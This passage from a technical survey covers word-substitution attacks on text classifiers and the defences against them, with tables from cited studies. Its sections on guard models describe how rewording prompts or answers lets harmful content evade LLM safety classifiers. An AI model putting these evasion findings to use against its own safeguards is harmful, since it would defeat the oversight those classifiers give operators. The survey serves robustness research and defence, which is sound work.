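These are untargeted attacks, so the percentages include label changes in both directions. To compare them with targeted attacks, Przybyła and colleagues use a score that also reflects the quality of the altered text. The score for each text is the product of three numbers: 1 if the label changed or 0 if it didn't, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and the similarity in spelling. For example, a changed label with similarities of 0.7 and 0.9 scores 0.63. The next table gives the average score of the best attack in each case.

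| Task | BERT, any change | BERT, evasion only | Gemma 7B, any change | Gemma 7B, evasion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

On biased news and fact checking, evasion was harder than changing the label in either direction, as Jin and colleagues also found. On rumours, the evasion score was about twice the score for changing the label in either direction. The make-up of the data may explain the difference. Unreliable texts are about half of the data for biased news and fact checking, but only 33% for rumours and 29% for propaganda. A classifier trained mostly on reliable texts may be easy to fool into labelling an unreliable text as reliable. The asymmetry in fake news detection therefore does not protect filters in general.

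Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and larger models are often more vulnerable than older ones. The evasion scores support this for fact checking, where the score was 27% higher against the larger Gemma model than against BERT. The differences were small on propaganda and rumours, and the larger model was far more robust on biased news. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers also read the 20 highest-scoring alterations for each task, all from BERT-ATTACK's attempts to fool the LSTM. Only 29% of the 80 texts kept exactly the same meaning as the original, but most of the others had harmless faults, such as a typing error or a change in an unimportant sentence. In 14 texts, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer be correct. Eight of these were rumours and none were propaganda. One alteration made a true claim false by saying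 that *Hannah and Her Sisters* was a 1987 film, when the accompanying evidence gave 1986, so a classifier was right to change its label. These 80 texts had the best automatic scores, so the average altered text was probably worse.

The CheckThat! competition of 2024 used the same four tasks and added a fifth, misinformation about COVID-19. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that six teams entered and that some teams' attacks clearly outperformed earlier ones. People then compared successful alterations of fact-checking texts with the originals. The published dataset, *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, labels 318 pairs "meaning preserved", 246 "meaning changed" and 116 "no sense".

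By this count, about 47% of the successful alterations kept the text's meaning. The figure is approximate because the labels add up to 680 pairs, while the overview describes 600. The figure also includes attacks that change characters instead of words. One team that altered only characters came last in the automatic ranking but did well with the human judges, who could still read the original words.

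A more recent competition tested classifiers that detect machine-written text. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the two best teams detected 97.7% of the machine-written texts in a test that included many kinds of alteration. Synonym substitution was among the three hardest to resist, with a figure of 61.3%, apparently the average detection rate across teams. It remained difficult even for teams that had the program that produced the alterations. Missed texts count as errors even if the substitutions changed their meaning, because the texts are still machine-written.

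### Toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, with full access to the models' internals. They used Jigsaw, a collection of comments by people, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups that a language model wrote. The attack changed the label of these shares of the 7,400 texts in each test:

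| Target classifier | Jigsaw | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| RoBERTa | 32.6% | 60.8% |

They also report that the attack reduced every classifier's accuracy to between 0.06% and 0.21%. These figures cannot cover all the texts, since RoBERTa kept its label on two-thirds of the Jigsaw comments. They seem to cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded, where accuracy is bound to be close to zero. RoBERTa labelled at least 93% of Jigsaw comments correctly before the attack, so its accuracy across all of them after the attack was about 60%.

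The attack's 67.9% success rate against BERT on the Jigsaw comments mostly measures how easily the classifier can be made to block harmless comments. The attack changed BERT's label on 5,026 of the 7,400 comments. Only 583 of the 7,400 were toxic, so at least 4,443 of the comments whose labels changed, or 88%, were harmless. In one published example, changing "the USA" to "the us" made the classifier label a complaint about absurdities in the immigration system as toxic.

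This also casts doubt on a proposed repair. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off single attention heads, small components of the network that combine information from different words. Switching off one head raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the altered Jigsaw comments by 70.4 percentage points. But at least 76% of RoBERTa's altered comments were harmless, so a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would score at least 76%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also describe such heads as detectors of toxic text, and without this one the classifier lost 11.6 points on an ordinary test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. The repair may mainly have made the classifier more lenient, which would make it easier to evade.

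Furniturewala and Zubiaga say the substitutions don't perceptibly change meaning, but one of their examples replaces "observations" with "terms". Without readers' judgements, we cannot tell how many of the toxic comments kept their meaning.

### How moderators can look for code words

Moderators can also use distributional similarity to find code words and euphemisms. The matches do not need to be exact synonyms, only words that people on a site use in place of ones the filter detects. No thesaurus lists such a word as a synonym, but the words around it can reveal that it is being used as one.

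Suppose a film forum hides posts that reveal a plot twist, and members start calling the twist "the pineapple". A moderator could find the new word in four steps:

1. Train word vectors on the forum's own posts.
2. List the nearest neighbours of words that the filter already looks for, such as "twist".
3. Compare these similarities with those in vectors trained on general text, and keep the words that are much closer on the forum.
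4. Read some posts that contain these words and decide what they mean.

With invented numbers, the comparison could look like this:

| Word | Cosine with "twist", forum posts | Cosine with "twist", general text |
|---|---|---|
| reveal | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| pineapple | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| soundtrack | 0.48 | 0.41 |

"Reveal" has the highest similarity to "twist" on the forum, but it is an associated word that is also fairly close to "twist" elsewhere. Only "pineapple" is much closer to "twist" on the forum than elsewhere. The comparison cannot show why a word's similarity has changed, so a new film called *Pineapple* could produce the same numbers. The comparison also works poorly for a new code word, because a vector based on a few occurrences is unreliable.

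Blocking the word "pineapple" would hide posts about pizza. The filter has to work out what the word means in each post, and a masked language model can help. If the moderator masks the word in "I never saw the pineapple coming", a model trained on the forum's posts might suggest "twist" or "ending". In "ham and pineapple", it would suggest other foods. The method relies on the model suggesting whatever fits the gap, which also makes these models unreliable for attacks. Platforms publish little about their moderation, so it is hard to know how widely they use such methods or how well the methods work.

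### Refusal classifiers and trigger words

Many refusal classifiers are language models that developers have trained further for the task, which researchers call guard models. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) explain in *Guarding the Meaning* that many systems show the guard model both the request and the answer but tell it to judge only the answer. A word substitution in the request should then affect the decision only indirectly, because the guard model is judging text that the user did not write.

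Checking the request and the answer separately catches more harmful exchanges than a single check. If their errors were independent, a request check that missed 30% of harmful exchanges and an answer check that missed 20% would together miss 6%. But guard models with similar training probably make similar errors, so together they would miss more than 6%.

A classifier that relies on trigger words blocks harmless text that contains them. XSTest, a collection of prompts for testing wrongful refusals, includes harmless requests that use "kill" in a technical sense, as in killing a computer process. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests with "kill" in a classifier's training data were harmful. A classifier that used only this word would give every request containing it a harm score of 0.9, including a question about how to kill a frozen program.

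Substituting near-synonyms can test whether a classifier relies on particular words, without using any harmful text. For example, a film student might ask, "How do I shoot a crowd scene at night?" If a hypothetical classifier scored this question 0.81 for harm, but scored it 0.07 with "film" in place of "shoot", it would be relying on the word "shoot". The usual definition of an attack excludes such cases because it requires the classifier to be right about the original text, and here it is right only about the altered version.

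Pinneri and Louizos found a similar error when a guard model checked answers. The model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Both answers are harmless refusals, and the word "unsafe" is a likely cause of the low score. Such trigger words do not always cause this error. In another of their tests, Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, gave an average score of 0.999 to a refusal containing "harmful discussions".

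### Guard models on new and reworded texts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The most accurate model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public collections but 33.8% on the 145 new ones. The new prompts differ from the public ones in their whole framing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of synonym substitution.

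The two sets also contain different shares of harmless prompts, about 500 of the 1,300 public ones and 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that allows nearly everything will therefore look much better on the public set. The last two columns below correct for this with estimates from Young's figures, assuming each model allowed all ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts blocked, public | Harmful prompts blocked, new |
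|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 24% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

If a model wrongly blocked some of the ten, its figure in the last column would be up to 7 points higher. Qwen3Guard's fall is as steep as Young reports. Nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point loss comes from the mix of prompts, since it blocked about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets.

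Young suggests that the models may have learned the style of the public collections or seen the prompts in training, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove this. Young also wrote the new prompts and accepts that they may favour kinds of attack expected to work. The conclusion that guard models match surface patterns instead of understanding harm is plausible, but testing it would require changing the words of a prompt while keeping everything else the same.

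Classifiers that blocked more harmful prompts often blocked more harmless ones too. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts, far more than the larger LlamaGuard-3-8B, but allowed only 64.1% of the harmless ones, compared with 97.3% for the 8B model. A community version of LlamaGuard allowed 99.4% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% of the harmful ones. The harmless prompts were mostly ordinary conversations, so these rates do not measure how the models handle "kill" in its technical sense.

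Pinneri and Louizos come closer to testing the effect of wording alone. They had a language model reword answers while keeping the meaning and tone, then compared the guard models' decisions on the original and on each rewording. The table shows the share of answers for which at least one rewording changed the decision, grouped by the original's safety score (up to 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.75 or more).

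| Guard model | Clearly unsafe | Uncertain | Clearly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Rewording almost never changed the guard models' classification of an answer they had rated clearly safe, but they often passed at least one rewording of an answer they had rated clearly unsafe. This asymmetry helps evaders and is the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found for fake news.

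The percentages in the "clearly unsafe" column look more alarming than they are, because an answer counts if even one of several rewordings changes the decision. For example, if each of ten independent rewordings had a 7% chance of changing the decision, the rate would be 52%. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that few answers fell into this group.

Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. For example, when "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new version allows people with permission to enter, so a higher score may be justified. Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to remove rewordings that did not keep the meaning. On sentence pairs rated by humans, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted were close enough in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the model then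 accepted less than 7% of the good pairs.

Further training on sets of rewordings reduced the average rate of changed decisions by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. Greater consistency is not always an improvement. After this training, Llama Guard rated both sentences about access as unsafe, at 0.12 and 0.44, even though they have different meanings.

There is little direct evidence on single-word substitution against refusal classifiers. Young changed the framing of whole requests, and Pinneri and Louizos reworded whole answers. Furniturewala and Zubiaga replaced individual words in texts for Llama Guard 2, an older guard model, but the texts were ToxiGen's statements about minority groups, not requests to a language model. A direct test would replace one word at a time in harmful and harmless requests, have readers judge whether the meaning and the correct decision had stayed the same,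 and report wrongful passes and wrongful blocks separately.

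## Defences that rely on lists of synonyms

An attacker and a defender can work from the same list of substitutes. The attacker searches the candidate sets S(w) for words that change the label, while the defender tries to make the classifier give the same label whichever listed words the attacker uses. Some defences only make successful alterations harder to find, while others prove that no combination of listed words changes the label of a given text.

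### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training runs an attack on the training texts and trains the classifier on both the originals and the altered versions, which keep their original labels. The early results conflict. Alzantot and colleagues found that it made their film-review classifier no more robust on new reviews. Jin and colleagues reported that it raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on single-sentence film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues averaged over five training runs with different random seeds and found no significant change in robustness. They also found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy, while training on examples from their stricter version of the attack did not.

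One likely cause is that the classifier learns to resist the old alterations and the attack then finds new ones. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, used PWWS to alter news texts, which reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 37.5%. A second network, trained on other PWWS examples, labelled 86.5% of the same altered texts correctly. When they ran PWWS directly against this second network, its accuracy fell to 52.0%.

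The number of possible versions of a text is another obstacle. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that the median IMDB review has 10³¹ versions under their list of substitutes. When they added four random versions of each review to the training data, a convolutional network's accuracy under a genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%, but even 64 versions per review did not make the network highly robust.

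Some of the added labels may also be wrong. If an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling" and the review keeps its positive label, the classifier learns to treat "baffling" as praise. This could explain why training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, sped up adversarial training with an attack called A2T. It ranks words by gradient in a single pass through the classifier and checks sentence similarity with a smaller model. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi could therefore attack the current classifier before every adversarial pass through the training data, so the examples changed as the classifier did. They generated examples equal to only 20% of the training set and found that more did not necessarily help.

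The table shows how often four attacks succeeded against BERT before and after this training.

| Attack | IMDB, before | IMDB, after | Single sentences, before | Single sentences, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% | 25.4% | 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
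| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 37.8% | 34.4% |

On IMDB, training with A2T protected BERT well against A2T and moderately against the other attacks. It barely affected TextFooler on single sentences, the kind of text on which Jin and colleagues had reported a gain. A2T has strict constraints, so TextFooler can use many substitutes that never appeared in training.

A2T training slightly raised ordinary accuracy on all three kinds of review, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB. A variant that took its substitutes from a masked language model lowered accuracy on all three. Yoo and Qi suggest that such models often produce substitutes that change the meaning, which would again put wrong labels in the training data.

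### Giving synonyms one code

Synonym encoding replaces each word with a code before the classifier receives the text. If a word and its substitute have the same code, exchanging them changes nothing. Wang and colleagues assign the codes as follows:

1. Take the most frequent word that has no code yet.
2. Find its ten nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted vectors.
3. If any of these neighbours has a code, give the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise, use the word itself as the code.
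4. Give the same code to every neighbour that still has none.

Suppose the program reaches "exciting" first, and its neighbours are "gripping" and "thrilling". The program gives all three words the code "exciting". If it later reaches "tense", whose only neighbour with a code is "gripping", it gives "tense" the code "exciting" too, even though "tense" and "exciting" are not neighbours. An attacker then gains nothing by replacing "gripping" with "tense", but the classifier also cannot distinguish "tense" from "exciting".

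Wang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, adversarial training and interval bounds, a certified defence explained below. On IMDB, the accuracy figures were:

| Classifier and defence | No attack | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, none | 88.7% | 4.4% | 7.1% |
| Convolutional network, adversarial training | 89.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Convolutional network, interval bounds | 78.6% | 72.5% | 71.5% |
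| Convolutional network, synonym encoding | 86.8% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| BERT, none | 92.3% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 92.5% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| BERT, synonym encoding | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

Synonym encoding reduced accuracy on unaltered text by two to three points and prevented most of the accuracy loss from attacks. Some attacks on the convolutional network still succeeded, so some substitutes must have had a different code from the original word.

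The codes erase differences between near-synonyms. If "slim" and "skinny" share a code, the classifier cannot learn to distinguish the compliment from the insult. Wang and colleagues respond to this objection with an experiment in which they replaced 10% of the words in news texts with arbitrary words. The accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell by only 2.4%, which they take as evidence that text classifiers tolerate such interference.

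This is a weak test of the objection. A news report contains many words that reveal its topic, so losing a few at random does little harm, whereas the verdict of a short review can depend on one adjective. The small loss of accuracy on IMDB is better evidence, but it is an average and could hide larger losses on reviews that depend on a fine distinction.

Merging every pair of neighbours would close the remaining gaps, but it would also merge opposites. Jia and colleagues grouped all words connected by a chain of neighbours in a vocabulary of 50,000. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

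Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, consider fixed codes too restrictive. Their defence replaces some words with random synonyms, both during training and when the classifier labels a text. On IMDB, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 13.5% to 81.2% without lowering its accuracy on unaltered text. Random substitution can give the same text a different score each time, which may itself disrupt an attack that compares scores. An attack that averaged scores over several queries might do better.

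### The worst case for a sum of words

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack may find substitutions that the first one missed. Certified robustness requires a proof that covers every combination of listed substitutes.

The proof is simple if the classifier adds one number per word and labels the text positive when the total is above zero. The substitute chosen for one word does not affect what the other words contribute, so the lowest possible total is the sum of the lowest contributions:

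lowest total = min over S(w₁) + min over S(w₂) + … + min over S(wₙ)

Here each S(w) includes the original word. With invented contributions, the text "clever gripping thriller" could look like this:

| Word | Contributions of the listed words | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| clever | clever 0.9, smart 0.7, crafty 0.1 | 0.1 |
| gripping | gripping 1.2, riveting 1.0, absorbing 0.4 | 0.4 |
| thriller | thriller 0.1, chiller −0.3 | −0.3 |

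The original total is 2.2, and the lowest possible total is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.2. This is still positive, so none of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions can change the label. The defender has to look up only eight numbers instead of scoring all 18 versions, and the difference grows quickly with the length of the text.

The result depends on the list. If S(gripping) also contained "clutching" with a contribution of −0.5, the lowest total would be −0.7 and the proof would fail. The altered text "crafty clutching chiller" would then actually change the label. When a classifier only adds up word contributions, there is always an actual text that produces the worst-case total.

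### Interval bounds

A neural network combines words in ways that a sum cannot represent, so the lowest score is much harder to find. Jia and colleagues instead calculate a range that is certain to contain it, using a method called interval bound propagation. For each position, they take the vectors of all the allowed words and record the lowest and highest value of every coordinate:

lⱼ = min over w in S(x, i) of v(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max over w in S(x, i) of v(w)ⱼ

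S(x, i) is the candidate set for position i in text x, and v(w)ⱼ is coordinate j of the vector for w. The range for each coordinate runs from the smallest to the largest v(w)ⱼ among the words in S(x, i), so the ranges form a box around the candidates' vectors. The method then calculates the lowest and highest outputs of each layer that the previous layer's ranges allow. For a weighted sum, the highest output uses the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. If every score in the final range gives the correct label, the method certifies the text.

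The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose "gripping" has the vector (0.9, 0.2), "riveting" (0.8, 0.4) and "absorbing" (0.3, 0.7). The box then runs from 0.3 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.7 in the second. If a unit in the network adds the two coordinates, the real words give 1.1, 1.2 and 1.0, but points in the box give anything from 0.5 to 1.6. Later layers can widen the range further. A certificate guarantees that no substitution from the list will change the classification, but because the ranges are wider than the real words require, some texts may be safe from these substitutions and still not receive one.

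Jia and colleagues reduce this looseness through training. They minimise

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the worst-case loss

where the loss measures the classifier's error and κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the worst case. Training starts with small boxes and expands them gradually to full size. The network also learns to rearrange the word vectors so that they fit more tightly into boxes. Without this last step, no convolutional network that they trained certified more than 52.2% of the reviews used for development.

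They tested the networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with these results:

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional network, random altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional network, interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM, interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly with a proof that no combination of listed synonyms changes the label. For the convolutional network trained with interval bounds, the true accuracy against the best possible attack must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. Calculating certificates for the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. Training with interval bounds lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

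*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) developed a similar defence in parallel, which also covers changes to single characters. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges in both defences grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to use with BERT. Its own method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

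### SAFER's random substitutions

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, avoids the problem by treating the classifier as a black box. It replaces every word w in the text with a random word from a set P(w), classifies the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label. P(w) holds at most 100 words by default and usually differs from the attacker's set S(w).

The proof depends on how much these sets overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces "gripping" with "riveting", and each word has a set of 100, of which they share 98. A draw from either set produces each shared word with the same probability, so the replacement can affect at most 2% of the draws. Let rᵢ be the smallest such overlap between the word at position i and any of its listed substitutes. Since the draws at different positions are independent, the replacements can change the share of votes for any label by at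 most

q = 1 − r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ

In the worst case, the correct label loses q and its closest rival gains q. The text is therefore certified if

(share for the correct label) − (share for its closest rival) − 2q > 0

With overlaps of 0.98, 0.95 and 1.00, the product is 0.931 and q is 0.069. If the classifier labels 80% of the random versions positive and 20% negative, the left side is 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.138 = 0.462, so SAFER certifies the text. SAFER estimates these percentages from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set, for example at 1%.

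These overlaps have to be very high in a long text. With 35 words that each have an overlap of 0.98, q is about 0.507, so 2q is larger than 1 and no vote can be decisive enough. IMDB reviews are much longer, but many of their words have an overlap of exactly 1. Ye and colleagues link words through chains of synonyms, and if the resulting group has no more than 100 members, every member uses the whole group as its P(w). Swapping one member for another then doesn't affect the draws, so SAFER erases the same distinctions within these groups as synonym encoding.

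On IMDB, SAFER certified 81.16% of reviews with a convolutional network, compared with 79.74% for the method of Jia and colleagues in the same test. With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35%. Both methods certified far fewer Amazon reviews, with 24.92% for SAFER and 14.00% for the method of Jia and colleagues.

Larger sets P(w) make the certificate easier to obtain but blur the text. Ye and colleagues varied the maximum size on IMDB with a convolutional network:

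| Maximum size of P(w) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At 1,000 words, the classifier is almost as accurate under the worst attack as without one, mainly because its ordinary accuracy has collapsed. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* similarly criticises SAFER's chains for connecting many unrelated words. In one of the paper's comparisons, SAFER's ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased.

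### Growth Bound Matrices

A method from July 2025 limits how strongly the classifier reacts to any change in its input. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* defines a Growth Bound Matrix M, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j. If a substitution changes each coordinate j by δⱼ, then

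change in output i ≤ Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

For example, if the entries are 0.5 and 2 and the coordinates change by 0.2 and 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. Training adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which pushes the classifier towards smaller changes in output. For an LSTM that reads text in both directions, this reduced the sum from 96.50 to 45.33.

The next table compares the method's accuracy with that of ordinary training and of interval bounds. The particle swarm attack is another population-based search.

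| Dataset and classifier | Defence | No attack | PWWS | Genetic attack | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | none | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | none | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
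| IMDB, two-way LSTM | interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | Growth Bound Matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo! topics, convolutional network | none | 72.6% | 6.8% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Yahoo! topics, convolutional network | interval bounds | 63.1% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Yahoo! topics, convolutional network | Growth Bound Matrix | 72.8% | 66.2% | 66.1% | 67.3% |

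The method was at least as accurate as interval bounds under every attack, and it avoided their loss of ordinary accuracy. On 500 IMDB reviews, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 90.6% and left ordinary accuracy at 92.1%. It worked less well for S4, a newer type of network for long sequences, whose accuracy was between 42.6% and 52.6% under three attacks.

These figures are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies, although the paper's introduction describes 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy" and puts it 16.7 points above interval bounds. Both numbers match the LSTM's results under the particle swarm attack, where interval bounds reached 67.6%. The inequality could in principle certify individual texts, but the results count only attacks that failed. The 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified is therefore a stronger claim than the 84.3%.

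### What a guarantee covers

A certificate covers only the listed substitutes, so a shorter list can raise certified accuracy without improving the classifier, and accuracies based on different lists are not comparable. The method of Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews in their own test and 79.74% in a test by Ye and colleagues, who used a different list.

If the list is too narrow, the defence does not cover ordinary rewording. Ye and colleagues allow substitutes with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's released program appears to go down to 0.5. This difference may help explain why Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews for SAFER with BERT, while the Growth Bound Matrix paper reports an accuracy of 9.5% for SAFER under TextFooler. Differences in setup could also have contributed, since SAFER's accuracy without an attack was 93.5% in the second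 test, higher than that of undefended BERT.

Most certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, which the same paper calls unrealistic. Certificates for word substitution also do not cover inserted words, deleted words or rewritten sentences. Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work.

A synonym list that is too wide can force a certified classifier to make mistakes. Suppose the list for "riveting" contains "baffling". A certificate that the classifier labels "a riveting ride" positive then proves that it also labels "a baffling ride" positive, which is probably wrong. Better training cannot fix this, because the certificate requires the same label for every substitution the list allows, including those that turn a positive text into a negative one.

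If a content filter's synonym list treats "moronic" and "silly" as interchangeable, a certificate for hiding "The plot is moronic" also guarantees that the filter hides "The plot is silly". This counts as a success in certified accuracy, which is calculated using only the label of the original text.

A synonym list can include wrong words and still omit valid synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that few counter-fitted neighbours are synonyms in the right sense. Changing the cosine threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *S-GBT* (2026) seeks a guarantee over the same kind of set, so it has the same limitation.

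Defenders can reply that a wide list is the cautious choice. If a longer list contains every word in a shorter one, a certificate for the longer list also covers the shorter one, and unsuitable words such as "motorbike" for "ride" cannot weaken it. Jia and colleagues chose a wider list for training, using all the neighbours to make the classifier robust to a larger range of changes. In testing, they allowed only substitutes that a language model scored as plausible in the sentence.

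The reply is sound as long as the extra texts are nonsense or keep their correct label. It does no harm if the classifier calls "a riveting motorbike" positive. But the reply fails for "a baffling ride", because somebody might write that, and the guarantee requires the classifier to mislabel it.

Caution also has a cost when nobody is attacking. With interval bounds, the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues made about 80 more mistakes per 1,000 ordinary reviews. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many texts have been altered. If p is the share of texts that an attacker has altered, the expected accuracies are roughly

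ordinary network: 89 − 81.1p and certified network: at least 81 − 6.8p

The two networks make equally many mistakes when p is about 0.11, or about one review in nine from an attacker. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer. This calculation assumes that every altered review keeps its correct label, which favours the certified network. It also counts all mistakes equally. An operator who considers one missed text worse than many wrongly blocked ones may accept the certified network even when a much smaller share of reviews comes from an attacker.
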